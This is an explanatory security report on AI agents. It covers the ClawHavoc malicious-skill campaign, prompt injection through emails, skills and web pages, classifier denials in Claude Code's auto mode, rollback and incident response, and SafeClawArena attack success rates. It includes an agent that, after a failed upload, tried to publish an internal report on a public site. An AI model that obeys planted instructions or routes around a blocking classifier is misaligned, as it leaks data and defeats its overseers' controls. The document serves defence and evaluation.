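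Some companies also have a legal duty to keep logs. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on the market, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation.

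Article 12 lists specific log contents, such as the times of each use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification. It sets no list of fields for other systems and doesn't mention hash chains. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough to comply, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or poor human oversight. This is not an official interpretation, but it is sensible advice, since a record that the bookkeeper clicked "approve" means little without a record of what the prompt showed.

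Organisations that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary. Article 19 sets the same minimum for logs that providers control. Microsoft's 90-day default is about half that, so a company with a high-risk agent would have to extend it. Data-protection law still applies to any personal data in the logs.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

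- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI built into the regulated products that Annex I covers.

An assistant that only pays supplier invoices is probably not high-risk, but one that assesses whether individuals are creditworthy would be. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives creditworthiness assessment as an example of a high-risk category.

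### Why a log cannot prove which instruction caused an action

The log can prove that the assistant opened email 17 before it proposed the payment, and can show that the payment's account number first appeared in that email. It can't prove that the hidden line in the email caused the proposal, because the prompt also contained the bookkeeper's request, a memory note and a skill's instructions. No step in the model's computation records which sentence was decisive.

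OWASP's format has a field for the agent's reasoning, such as "User requested customer information". That text is weak evidence, like the reason an agent gives to a gateway.

Microsoft's toolkit can reconstruct a decision and marks each detail as observed or inferred, with a confidence score. By default, it searches only those audit log entries recorded within five seconds before or after the decision. An email that the agent opened a minute earlier would appear only if another source, such as the trace, supplied it. The toolkit also scores the reconstruction's completeness based on five required fields. None of them covers what the agent had read, so the reconstruction could score 100% without mentioning the email.

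Rerunning the step gives better evidence of whether the suspicious line influenced the assistant. An investigator restores the prompt, runs it several times with and without the line, and compares the results. If the assistant proposes the fraudulent payment in 9 of 10 runs with the line and in none of 10 without it, the line very probably influenced the proposal. The test requires the full prompt, the same model version and the same settings, so it may be impossible if the prompt was redacted or the model has been retired.

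The test can also mislead when there are two causes. If the email and a poisoned memory note both name the fraudster's account, removing only one may change nothing, so each will look harmless. The investigator has to remove both to see the effect, and should treat both as hostile when cleaning up.

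## How is knowledge of attacks shared?

Once an investigator knows which skill or email caused an incident, other companies can use the details, which security teams call threat intelligence, to block the same attack. For agents, threat intelligence covers the hashes of malicious files, the accounts that published them, the network addresses the files contact, software versions with known flaws, the wording of malicious instructions and the techniques that attackers reuse. An indicator is any of these that a defender can search for.

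### The ClawHavoc campaign

In late January 2026, Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi used an OpenClaw agent to help check all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi (2026) reported on 1 February that 341 of them were malicious and that 335 of those seemed to belong to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube utilities, updaters and Google Workspace connectors. Their instructions told users to install a "prerequisite" designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The Hacker News (2026) reported that another group, OpenSourceMalware, had flagged the same campaign and found that the skills shared a server.

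The campaign had moved quickly. *ClawHavoc*, by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese antivirus company, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven attackers released 386 more, 354 of them from one account. By 5 February, Antiy had traced 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, two of which had uploaded 1,067 (90%) of the packages. Banning those two accounts would have stopped most of the uploads, but only until the attackers opened new ones, since ClawHub required only that publishers have a GitHub account at least a week old.

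ClawHub's operators removed most of the malicious skills within days, but Antiy found 60 packages from one account still on the site, with 14,285 downloads in total. The download figure isn't a count of victims, since some people download a skill twice and others ignore its instructions.

### Why the counts differ

| Count | Source | What it covers | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 341 | Koi | Malicious skills among the 2,857 on the site | 1 February |
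| 1,184 | Antiy CERT | Malicious packages ever on the site, including removed ones | 5 February |
| 824 | Koi | Koi's running total, as the site grew to over 10,700 skills | 16 February |

These totals overlap, so adding them up would count many skills two or three times. Dividing Antiy's 1,184 by the 3,498 skills on the site that day would overstate the malicious share, because most of the 1,184 were already gone. Koi's first count is the best guide to the risk users faced at the time, when about 12% of available skills were malicious. Antiy's longer list is more useful for checking a computer, because removing a skill from a marketplace doesn't remove installed copies.

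Counts of malicious skills also depend on how "malicious" is defined. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit of 2,556 skills, found 49 that were likely malicious. Snyk counted 1,467 skills with at least one security flaw, such as careless handling of passwords, 534 with a critical flaw, and 76 that were confirmed malicious. Obot's *The New Supply Chain Frontier* describes the 1,467 flawed skills as "1,467 malicious payloads", although it also gives the figure of 76.

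### How long an indicator lasts

| Indicator | What an attacker must do to escape it | Useful life |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Change one byte | Until the next altered copy |
| Publisher account | Open another account | Perhaps a week |
| Network address | Rent another server | Hours to months |
| Malicious instruction | Reword it | Long, if attackers keep copying it |
| Technique | Find another way to reach the victim | Often months or more |
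| Vulnerable version | Nothing, because the flaw is in the defender's software | Until nobody runs that version |

Attackers don't always replace servers and programs that have been identified. Unit 42 found one of the original ClawHavoc servers still delivering malware to new victims more than three months after Koi had published its address. But on 17 May an account published two skills that used the same fake prerequisite with a new server and a new program. Neither skill matched the hashes and addresses from February, and ClawHub's automatic checks did not block them. A rule that looked for the fake prerequisite could have caught both, though it would also have flagged legitimate skills that need other software.

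An address can also change hands. *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article that the company OX Security contributed to The Hacker News, describes 15,465 public listings of MCP servers at 5,095 distinct host names. Six of those names were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A blocked address can likewise pass to an honest owner, so each address entry should have an expiry date, after which someone checks it again.

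### From an advisory to a block

Suppose the office assistant runs on OpenClaw, and the company's administrator sees Koi's advisory on Monday, 2 February.

1. **Verify it.** The administrator reads Koi's original report and looks for support from someone who investigated separately, as OpenSourceMalware did. A second list may only repeat the first. Antiy's later report cites Koi and gives the same five server addresses, so that part of it is weak confirmation.
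2. **Match it against the agent bill of materials.** Koi lists the malicious skills by name, and some names are as ordinary as "update". The inventory therefore needs each skill's publisher and version as well. Koi's three file hashes belong to the programs that victims downloaded, so comparing them with the hashes of installed skills would find nothing, even on an infected machine.
3. **Block the component.** The administrator stops the harness from loading the skill and blocks the attackers' servers on the company network. One indicator is a page on a public text-sharing site. The block should cover that page only, because other people use the site for legitimate work.
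4. **Search past logs.** The search should start at 27 January, when the first malicious skill appeared. The agent's log can show whether it loaded the skill. If the bookkeeper followed the instructions and ran the "prerequisite" by hand, only the computer's own records or the network's would show it.
5. **Correct mistakes.** OffSeq's *341 Malicious Clawed Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting*, an entry in a threat feed, lists the address of Clawdex among the campaign's indicators. Clawdex is Koi's own tool for looking up malicious skills, so a company that blocked every entry would have cut off its own look-ups. Deleting the block by hand isn't enough if the feed restores it the next day. The administrator should record a lasting exception with a reason and tell the feed's operator.

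A match in step 4 means that an attacker may already have the company's passwords, and the work moves from blocking to repair.

### Shared names for flaws and techniques

A CVE number identifies a software vulnerability, so advisories, scanners and inventories can all refer to it the same way. For example, CVE-2026-25253 identifies a flaw in OpenClaw that let an attacker run commands after a single click by the user. According to Antiy, version 2026.1.29 fixed it. A company that records its OpenClaw version can tell at once whether it needs the update.

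Flaws in many agent products now have CVE numbers. Help Net Security mentions one in widely used MCP software, rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity, and two in major coding tools. But CVE numbers are a poor fit for attacks like ClawHavoc, in which attackers persuaded users to install malware. It exploited no flaw in OpenClaw, so no update would have stopped it.

People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* describes a dispute over how Anthropic's MCP software starts local servers. OX Security considers it a critical vulnerability because it can let an attacker run any command. Anthropic called it expected behaviour because the user has to approve the change to the settings file. OX's research led to ten CVEs rated high or critical and helped to patch many projects. A company that searches only for CVE numbers could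 miss the same weakness in a product that nobody has examined.

The American nonprofit MITRE maintains **MITRE ATLAS**, a public knowledge base of techniques for attacking AI systems, with real cases and countermeasures. Two security teams can use it to recognise that they have seen the same technique, even if the files and servers involved differ.

MITRE ATLAS's coverage of agents has grown quickly. Its *Updates* (2025) lists new techniques such as stealing credentials from an agent's configuration and sending data out through the agent's tools. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies helped add or develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and 20 case studies, focusing particularly on agents and language models. MITRE now publishes updates monthly. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* puts the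 May 2026 release at about 101 techniques and 57 case studies.

MITRE also applied the catalogue to OpenClaw soon after ClawHavoc. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) describes how MITRE's team mapped the incidents to techniques and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. A defence at a chokepoint may stop several attacks at once.

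ATLAS doesn't detect anything itself, and a vendor that says it "covers" a technique may detect only one version of it. Sundar's research centre has found this problem with ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks, where high claimed coverage can hide gaps in actual detection.

### Components that were never clean

Between July and October 2026, OX Security analysed 542,207 open-source components from npm and PyPI, two large public software libraries, and from collections of MCP servers and skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection or tool poisoning (malicious text in a tool's description) appeared in 22% of the MCP servers that OX flagged, and code that runs during installation or loading appeared in 16%. Among flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%. A scanner built for ordinary software packages, which looks mainly for malicious installation code, would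 therefore find little in skills.

OX also found that 82% "were malicious in their first observed version". Infosecurity Magazine gives this figure right after two others about MCP servers but doesn't say what it is a percentage of. It most likely means 82% of the malicious cases, either among MCP servers or across all four collections, and can't mean that 82% of all MCP servers are malicious.

On that reading, comparing a new version with an earlier one usually wouldn't reveal a malicious component, because there was no clean earlier version. Pinning would preserve the malicious version. Defenders have to judge the first version on its contents and on other people's reports. Waiting a week before installing anything new would also help, since Koi exposed ClawHavoc a day after its largest release, but it wouldn't help with a skill that nobody has examined.

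But "first observed" may not mean first published. If a server turned malicious in May and OX first recorded it in July, it would count towards the 82%.

Components that become malicious through a later update can still do a lot of damage, because a clean history attracts users. Help Net Security describes postmark-mcp, a malicious MCP package that had 15 clean versions before its publisher added a line of code to steal data. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers copied skills and added malicious code later, and that one family of skills reached 1.7 million downloads. Monitoring updates is therefore worthwhile, even if most malicious components are malicious from the start.

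Remote MCP servers are harder to check at any stage. OX found that 67% ran on their publisher's own infrastructure, where nobody else can verify the code. A hash of the public source code is of little use if the server runs different code.

### Prompt injection on the public web

Most of the injections Google found in its web archive were pranks, helpful context for AI assistants, attempts to promote a business over its rivals, or attempts to keep AI agents away. The pranks included a hidden request that AI assistants change their tone. The few malicious ones, which aimed to steal data or delete files, looked mostly like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

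Google did not publish the number of pages behind the 32% rise in malicious injections, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The archive also leaves out most social media. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication, but two measurements three months apart are weak evidence of a lasting trend.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) provide the missing counts for one month in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of the same archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in a million. Site operators had placed about 81% of the injections.

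Cases from two other search services brought the total to about 15,400, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of these cases. A short list of text patterns could therefore catch most of the known cases. But both studies began with searches for known phrases, so they would have missed an injection written as an ordinary business message.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested the injections on 13 models summarising web pages. Smaller models followed up to 8% of the injections when they received a page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. A harness can apply this by keeping that structure when it passes a page to the model.

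### Biased reports and poisoned feeds

Most of this intelligence comes from companies that sell protection. Koi's report ends by inviting readers to see its product, and OX's article advertises a report and a webinar. Unit 42 cites Koi's findings, but Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, lists Koi's software among its products, so the citation adds little independent support. Unit 42's own discoveries are stronger evidence, because OpenClaw deleted all five skills Unit 42 reported and banned the accounts behind them.

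A finding can be accurate even when the company publishing it has a commercial motive. Koi named every malicious skill in its first count, so others can check its work. A percentage published without such a list deserves more caution. Palo Alto Networks shares its findings privately with other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, who can then protect their customers quickly, but a small company outside such a group depends on what its suppliers or public lists provide.

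Attackers can also abuse the reporting system. After ClawHavoc, ClawHub began to hide any skill that three different users had reported, and let each user have up to 20 reports open at once. Three dishonest accounts could therefore hide 20 honest skills, perhaps including a competitor's skill or a security tool. Koi also found malicious skills doing the reverse by posing as security scanners.

If a company automatically blocks every entry in a feed, the feed's operator and anyone who breaks into the feed gain power over the company's agents. A false entry for the bank's address would stop the Friday payments. The company can automatically block new installations whose hashes exactly match entries from a trusted source, and send a person any entry that affects something it already relies on. Advisories may also quote malicious instructions word for word, so ordinary software should extract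 the hashes, versions and addresses before any agent reads the text.

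## What can be repaired automatically?

Remediation begins once a check or a report has found a problem. Software cannot undo a leak after a stranger has read the leaked ledger, and repairs made in response to a false alarm cause harm themselves. A response should therefore require stronger evidence if it is more disruptive or cannot be reversed. The table lists responses roughly from least to most disruptive.

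| Response | Evidence it should require | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the agent | One suspicious phrase or unusual score | Yes, the agent can carry on |
| Deny the action and let the agent try another way | One verdict from a rule or classifier | Yes, a person can approve the action later |
| Pause the agent | Repeated denials, or one doubtful action that nobody could undo | Yes, unless a deadline passes |
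| Stop the session | Signs that planted text has taken over the agent | Partly, because half-finished steps remain |
| Quarantine an extension | A match with known malware, or a record of the extension doing harm | Yes, if the software moves the files instead of deleting them |
| Revoke a credential | A record that something read it without needing to | No, every program that used it needs a new one |
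| Restore files | A clean earlier copy and a list of later changes | Yes, if the software saves the current version first |
| Undo outside effects | Confirmation that the action happened, and a person's agreement that it was wrong | Often not, since a cancelled hotel room may go to someone else |

Waiting can also cause harm, so a company should require less evidence to revoke a token that can move money than one that can only read a calendar.

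### Denials and second attempts

When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the session continues. In the original design, the agent received the denial with the reason and an instruction to find a safer path, not a way around the block. Control returns to a person after three denials in a row or 20 in a session.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, in most sessions the agent now receives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive denials, but the session total keeps rising until it reaches its own limit. If nobody was available to ask, reaching either limit used to end the run. Now the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, so a company that leaves an agent alone overnight may want to add its own stopping rule.

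False positives are tolerable because they rarely reach these limits. At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls before 20 were wrongly blocked, and three unrelated false positives in a row would almost never happen. False positives do cluster, though, because a classifier that doesn't know a server belongs to the company may block every call to it. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually have a cause of this kind. Handing control back to a person then gives them a reason to correct the settings.

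The drawback of letting an agent try again is that it may find a permitted way to do the same harm. If a classifier misses 17% of overeager actions and judges each attempt independently, there is a 43% chance that at least one of three attempts gets through. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that blocked one version will probably block a close copy, but it may miss a different route to the same result. In a case Anthropic describes from its own offices, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode denied that. The agent was reacting to an ordinary error, but a denial could also lead an agent to try another route.

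A harness can reduce the risk by recording the effect it blocked rather than the command. If a rule blocks a payment to an unknown account, the harness should refuse every later payment to that account, whatever the amount or the tool, until the bookkeeper approves the account. The refusal can name a safe next step, such as asking the bookkeeper. In ActPlane, agents complied far more often when they received that kind of explanation.

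### What can be undone, and what can't

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for a true undo. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user must already have the authority to write it back, and nobody outside may have seen or acted on the changed version. They sort actions into five classes, which would apply to the office assistant roughly like this:

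| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing changes | Opening an invoice |
| Restorable | All three conditions hold | Editing a ledger that keeps old versions |
| Compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Paying an honest supplier twice |
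| Irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect | Emailing the ledger to a stranger |

A refund for the double payment compensates the company but does not erase the first transfer, and it depends on the supplier's cooperation. If the money went to a fraudster, the company may not get a refund. If data was disclosed, the company can change a leaked password or warn the people affected, but restoring a backup does not undo the disclosure.

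Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. Of the 203 that change something, they classed 115 (57%) as irreversible. These labels are a draft. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample of 148 with AI help, only about half of the new ratings matched the draft. Nearly all the others were for a less reversible class, so the draft probably doesn't overstate irreversibility.

Restoring a file can erase later work. In tests where an agent edited a file and a person then changed it, restoring the whole file removed the agent's edit but also erased the person's work every time. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one, kept the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged so that a person could resolve the conflict. The office assistant's ledger also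 needs a three-way merge if the bookkeeper has worked in it since the bad edit.

### Rollback and compensating actions

Many agent frameworks can return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's state. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 347 tasks on each of five systems and restored a random checkpoint from each run. In 67% of the 1,735 runs, the checkpoint left out part of the system's own state that could change the outcome. For example, an agent might remove malware from a project, scan the project and record a pass. If a rollback restores the old files but keeps the scan result, the agent may release the malware as verified. *AgentRewind* (2026) addresses this mismatch by restoring the agent's context and environment together, while keeping a memory of what the agent learned from the failed attempt.

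A checkpoint doesn't include the bank's records. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed outside resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the saved record of it. When the agent acted first and recorded afterwards, recovery failed in 90 cases, usually by repeating the action. When it recorded first, recovery failed in 93, usually by skipping an action that had never happened. Changing the order doesn't solve the problem. The harness should treat the result as uncertain until the outside service supplies evidence, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends. In the Friday run, the harness should check the invoice number with the bank before paying again.

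To undo effects that a checkpoint can't reach, researchers have borrowed the saga, a database technique that pairs each step with an action that reverses it. *SagaLLM* (2025) has a language model plan the steps and their reversals in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation* (RAC; Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) instead logs what the agent actually does and pairs each tool with one that reverses it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". Developers can supply the pairs, and a language model looks for any that are missing. If a call fails, RAC retries it when the error looks temporary, then tries an alternative, and finally reverses the completed calls, starting with the latest.

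On customer-service tasks, agents with RAC succeeded in 97% of airline cases, 100% of retail cases and 99% of telecom cases. A plain agent managed 82%, 90% and 45%. An agent could also succeed by declining a task and leaving nothing behind, so these rates say little about rollback itself. The better test was a group booking in which the third of three flights always failed and the agent had to cancel the first two:

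| System | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 0 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs |
| SagaLLM | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RAC | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and newer models may do better. But given these results, a company shouldn't assume that an agent will cancel what it has booked.

RAC also assumes that a tool with no known partner has no effects to undo, so after a bank transfer it could report a complete rollback even though the money was gone. Waghmare and Sufi more safely assume that an unknown tool is irreversible. *POLAR* (2026) looks for a way to undo a call before the call runs, and blocks the call if it can't find a good enough one.

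### A bad skill and a stolen token

Suppose a monitor finds on Tuesday that the invoice-matching skill has read the bank token. The skill has also changed a setting, so that payments to new accounts no longer need the bookkeeper's approval. The company could respond in this order:

1. **Contain.** It stops the session, suspends scheduled jobs and disconnects the machine from the network without switching it off. It also asks the bank to hold outgoing payments.
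2. **Save the evidence.** It copies the skill, the settings, the agent's memory and the logs to another system.
3. **Quarantine.** It blocks the skill on every machine and removes anything else the skill installed.
4. **Replace the token.** From a clean machine, it revokes the old token and creates one with narrower permissions.
5. **Restore.** It puts back the approved settings, reverses bad edits to the ledger, and rebuilds the agent's memory from notes whose origin it can trace.
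6. **Check.** It compares the bank statement with the ledger from the day the skill arrived and looks for new payees. It then proposes a small test payment to a new account, to confirm that the assistant asks for approval again, before lifting the hold.

If the company put a new token on the machine before quarantining the skill, the skill could read that one too. It could also undo a setting that the company restored too early. Deleting the skill before copying it would destroy evidence of where the token went.

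Many incident plans call for revoking credentials at once. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, puts this first in its containment list, but *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) describes a case where it could backfire. In August 2026, a worm that spread through keyv and other packages in the npm software library stole developers' tokens and planted start-up commands in coding agents' settings. It also left behind a program that checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still worked and, once the token failed, would run whatever command the attacker had supplied. In a related worm from May, that command deleted the user's home folder, according to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud*.

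Disconnecting the machine is safe in this case because the program gets no reply from GitHub, so it cannot detect that the token has failed. Marinho recommends isolating the machine, saving the evidence and cleaning up before replacing any credentials. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes a similar order that the software company planned in May.

A bank token complicates this advice because a thief can use it from anywhere. The hold in step 1 guards against this until the token is revoked. If the bank can't place a hold, the company should probably revoke the token as soon as every machine that held it is offline. By Marinho's reasoning, the trap can't react while a machine is offline because it gets no reply, but the machines must stay offline until someone cleans or rebuilds them.

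Akamai found that the May worm's changes to agent settings remained after the infected package was removed, so quarantining a skill may not remove everything it left. If the skill ran its own code, rebuilding the machine is safer than cleaning it, because cleaning may miss some changes. Marinho and CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages* (2026) both advise rebuilding.

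Software can carry out the first steps of a response within seconds, but models have been unreliable at planning the whole response. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) gave 23 models the disks of ten hacked servers and asked for a report and a repair plan. No model found and fixed everything on any server. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 79% for detection and 66% for planning, and newer models have since replaced it. Plans often removed the visible malware but left out replacing leaked credentials, blocking the attacker's outgoing connection or checking that the service still worked. A company can put those steps in a fixed checklist that runs regardless of what the model proposes.

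### When the repair does the damage

A repair triggered by a **false alarm** can cause an outage. About half of the alerts at Uber were false, so revoking a credential after each one would often have been unnecessary. If the office assistant's monitor wrongly quarantines the bank server on a Friday, no supplier gets paid. Holding only payments to new accounts would contain most of the risk and let other payments go out. A company can also run a new response in report-only mode for a few weeks and cap the number of automatic repairs per hour, so that one bad rule can't disable every agent.

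An agent can also get stuck repeating repairs. When Perera and colleagues removed the limits on SagaLLM's planning and token use, it ran about 34,000 needless compensating actions on a scheduling problem with no solution. They had rewritten parts of SagaLLM to get it working, so the original might behave differently. There is little other evidence on the resources that repairs use. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that systems detect errors in their stored state much more often than they undo the consequences. It found no work that set targets for how quickly an agent should recover.

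**Attackers** can also trigger a repair on purpose, as the npm worms' authors tried to do. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed that an outsider could exploit automatic recovery to make an agent pay twice. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. They propose, but haven't yet built, a log of irreversible actions kept outside the agent. If the agent repeated a request after a restore, the log would return the original result and the action wouldn't run again. Single-use approvals need similar protection, because a restored agent may still hold an approval it has already used. In their tests, a server that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

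A repair program with **excessive privileges**, such as the power to revoke any token, rewrite any setting and delete any extension, is a better target for attackers than the agent it protects. It doesn't need all that power. The office assistant's repair program could be allowed to disable tokens but not create them, and to restore settings only to versions that a person has approved. It should also act on structured alerts, not on text that an attacker may have written.

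Backups need separate protection because an agent or repair program that can delete them can make a small mistake permanent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends denying ordinary agents access to backup accounts, preventing agents from expiring old copies in bulk, and storing at least one copy offline or under separate administration.

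## How well do the functions work together?

Every function described so far misses some attacks, so a company that installs several relies on one to catch what another misses. How well this works depends on how often each function misses an attack and whether they miss the same ones.

### When two checks miss the same attack

Suppose an injection filter and an approval classifier each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 10% of 10%, or 1%. If both miss exactly the same attacks, the pair still misses 10%, and the second check adds nothing. In general:

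*share missed by both* = *share missed by the first* × *share of those that the second also misses*

Vendors rarely publish the last number, because testers usually run each check separately on all the attacks. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, even a weak correlation of 0.2 between their misses means that 2.8% of attacks will get past both, nearly three times the 1% expected if the misses were independent. In Anthropic's comparison, human testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, compared with about 16 expected if the misses were independent.

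Checks tend to fail together when they share an input, a model or a machine. Two language models that read the same forged invoice may both accept it. A rule that looks up the account number in the supplier register uses different information, so the invoice's wording can't affect the result. An attacker who can practise against the whole system will look for attacks that every check misses, so an estimate that assumes the checks fail independently is too optimistic.

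Letting either of two checks block an action catches more attacks than requiring both to agree, but it also raises more false alarms. Suppose the checks are independent, and each misses 10% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless actions. If either can block an action, together they miss 1% of attacks and flag about 2% of harmless actions. If both have to agree, they miss 19% of attacks and flag only 0.01% of harmless actions.

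### SafeClawArena

Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, tested whole systems instead of single checks. Their benchmark, SafeClawArena, has 406 tasks on four attack surfaces:

- **Extensions (100 tasks).** A malicious skill contains hidden instructions, a plugin or a script.
- **Stored state (60 tasks).** Someone alters the agent's memory or settings to change what it does later.
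- **Outgoing data (146 tasks).** Passwords or tokens leak through messages, tool calls or logs.
- **Incoming text (100 tasks).** A document that the user asks the agent to read contains planted instructions.

Each task runs the real agent platform in a fresh container, with only the Google services simulated. The team plants fake credentials, each with a unique marker, and software searches nine output channels, including replies, memory and logs, for those markers. To test stored state, the software checks whether a planted instruction survives a restart and affects a later conversation. To test incoming text, it checks whether the agent departed from the user's request.

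The team tested OpenClaw and two hardened versions of it. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs the harness and the agent's tools under separate user accounts. SeClaw, from a research group, adds checks on skills, memory, inputs and outputs. The attack success rates were:

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
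| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |

Malicious plugins succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model the agent used. A plugin's code never passes through the model, so the model cannot block it. SeClaw does not load plugins bundled with skills, so the same attacks always failed there.

The rates don't measure how likely an attacker is to succeed against a typical user. Some tasks have no attacker. In one category, the user asks to see a project's configuration, and the agent displays the passwords in it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also released newer models since the test. The plugin result should still hold for newer models in any harness that loads plugins the same way.

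### Why SeClaw helped GPT-5.4 more than Opus 4.6

Niu and colleagues say that Opus gained almost nothing from SeClaw because few attacks succeeded against it anyway. Their results for each surface suggest a different explanation:

| Surface | GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 on SeClaw | Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw | Opus 4.6 on SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extensions | 77.0% | 24.0% | 54.0% | 18.0% |
| Stored state | 76.7% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 31.7% |
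| Outgoing data | 67.8% | 14.4% | 8.2% | 17.1% |
| Incoming text | 61.0% | 26.0% | 17.0% | 23.0% |

With Opus, SeClaw reduced the number of successful extension attacks by 36, but 32 more attacks succeeded on the other three surfaces. The increase for incoming text could be due to chance, but the increase for stored state is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation.

SeClaw did help Opus, though the overall success rate doesn't show it. Niu and colleagues also calculated a security score from 0 to 1, which gives partial credit when only some credentials leak and weights the leaks by severity. With SeClaw, Opus's score rose from 0.69 to 0.85, and about half of the increase came from less severe leaks of outgoing data.

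Hardening can also move a leak elsewhere. On OpenClaw, an agent sends a notification as free text and can leave the password out. SeClaw's notification tool has a required message field, and some models filled it with the real credential. Niu and colleagues use this to explain why attacks through incoming text succeeded more often against Gemini 3.1 Pro on SeClaw (71%) than on OpenClaw (58%). SeClaw's fuller transcripts also copied credentials from tool calls into the log, so the audit function exposed any that the model had not removed.

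Of the 406 attacks, 26 were impossible against SeClaw because it lacks the features they need. These were the 20 plugin attacks and 6 attacks on settings SeClaw doesn't have. Successful attacks on GPT-5.4 fell by 194, from 283 to 89, so the missing features explain at most 13% of the drop. Among the other 380 attacks, the success rate still fell from 68–69% to 23% for GPT-5.4, but it rose from 17–18% to 22% for Opus.

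The remaining improvement for GPT-5.4 can't all be credited to SeClaw's security checks. SeClaw also clears the agent's context between tasks and connects to the agent differently, and the team did not switch the defences off one at a time.

### Eleven defences, none of them complete

Niu and colleagues list eleven defences that together would cover every attack in the benchmark. None of the three platforms had fully implemented any of them in the early 2026 versions that the team examined. The last column compares SeClaw with OpenClaw on the attacks that each defence should stop, averaged over the five models.

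| Defence | Partly present in | Change in attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Signing of skills | None | |
| Sandbox for skills | NemoClaw, SeClaw | Not reported |
| Permission checks on skills | All three | −28 points |
| Scanning of skill contents | SeClaw | −66 points |
| Integrity checks on memory | SeClaw | −1 point |
| Locked settings | None | |
| Leak detection in outputs | All three | −12 points |
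| Separation between tasks | SeClaw | −14 points |
| Credential vault | None | |
| Filtering of incoming text | SeClaw | −6 points |
| Tracing each action to the user's request | SeClaw | −9 points |

The largest change comes mostly from the missing plugin loader rather than from scanning. SeClaw's memory checks made almost no difference to the attacks they are meant to stop. Buyers therefore can't judge a product by the number of defences it lists.

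A credential vault looks like the most useful missing piece. It gives the agent a placeholder instead of the password, and the harness inserts the real value only when an authorised call needs it. Niu and colleagues judge, without having tested it, that a vault would cover nine of the ten categories of outgoing leaks, because a model can't repeat a password it has never received.

### Gaps across eleven systems

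Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, ask what a complete set of defences would have to guarantee. Three of them also worked on SafeClawArena. They propose four properties:

- **Instruction integrity:** every action traces back to an instruction from the real user.
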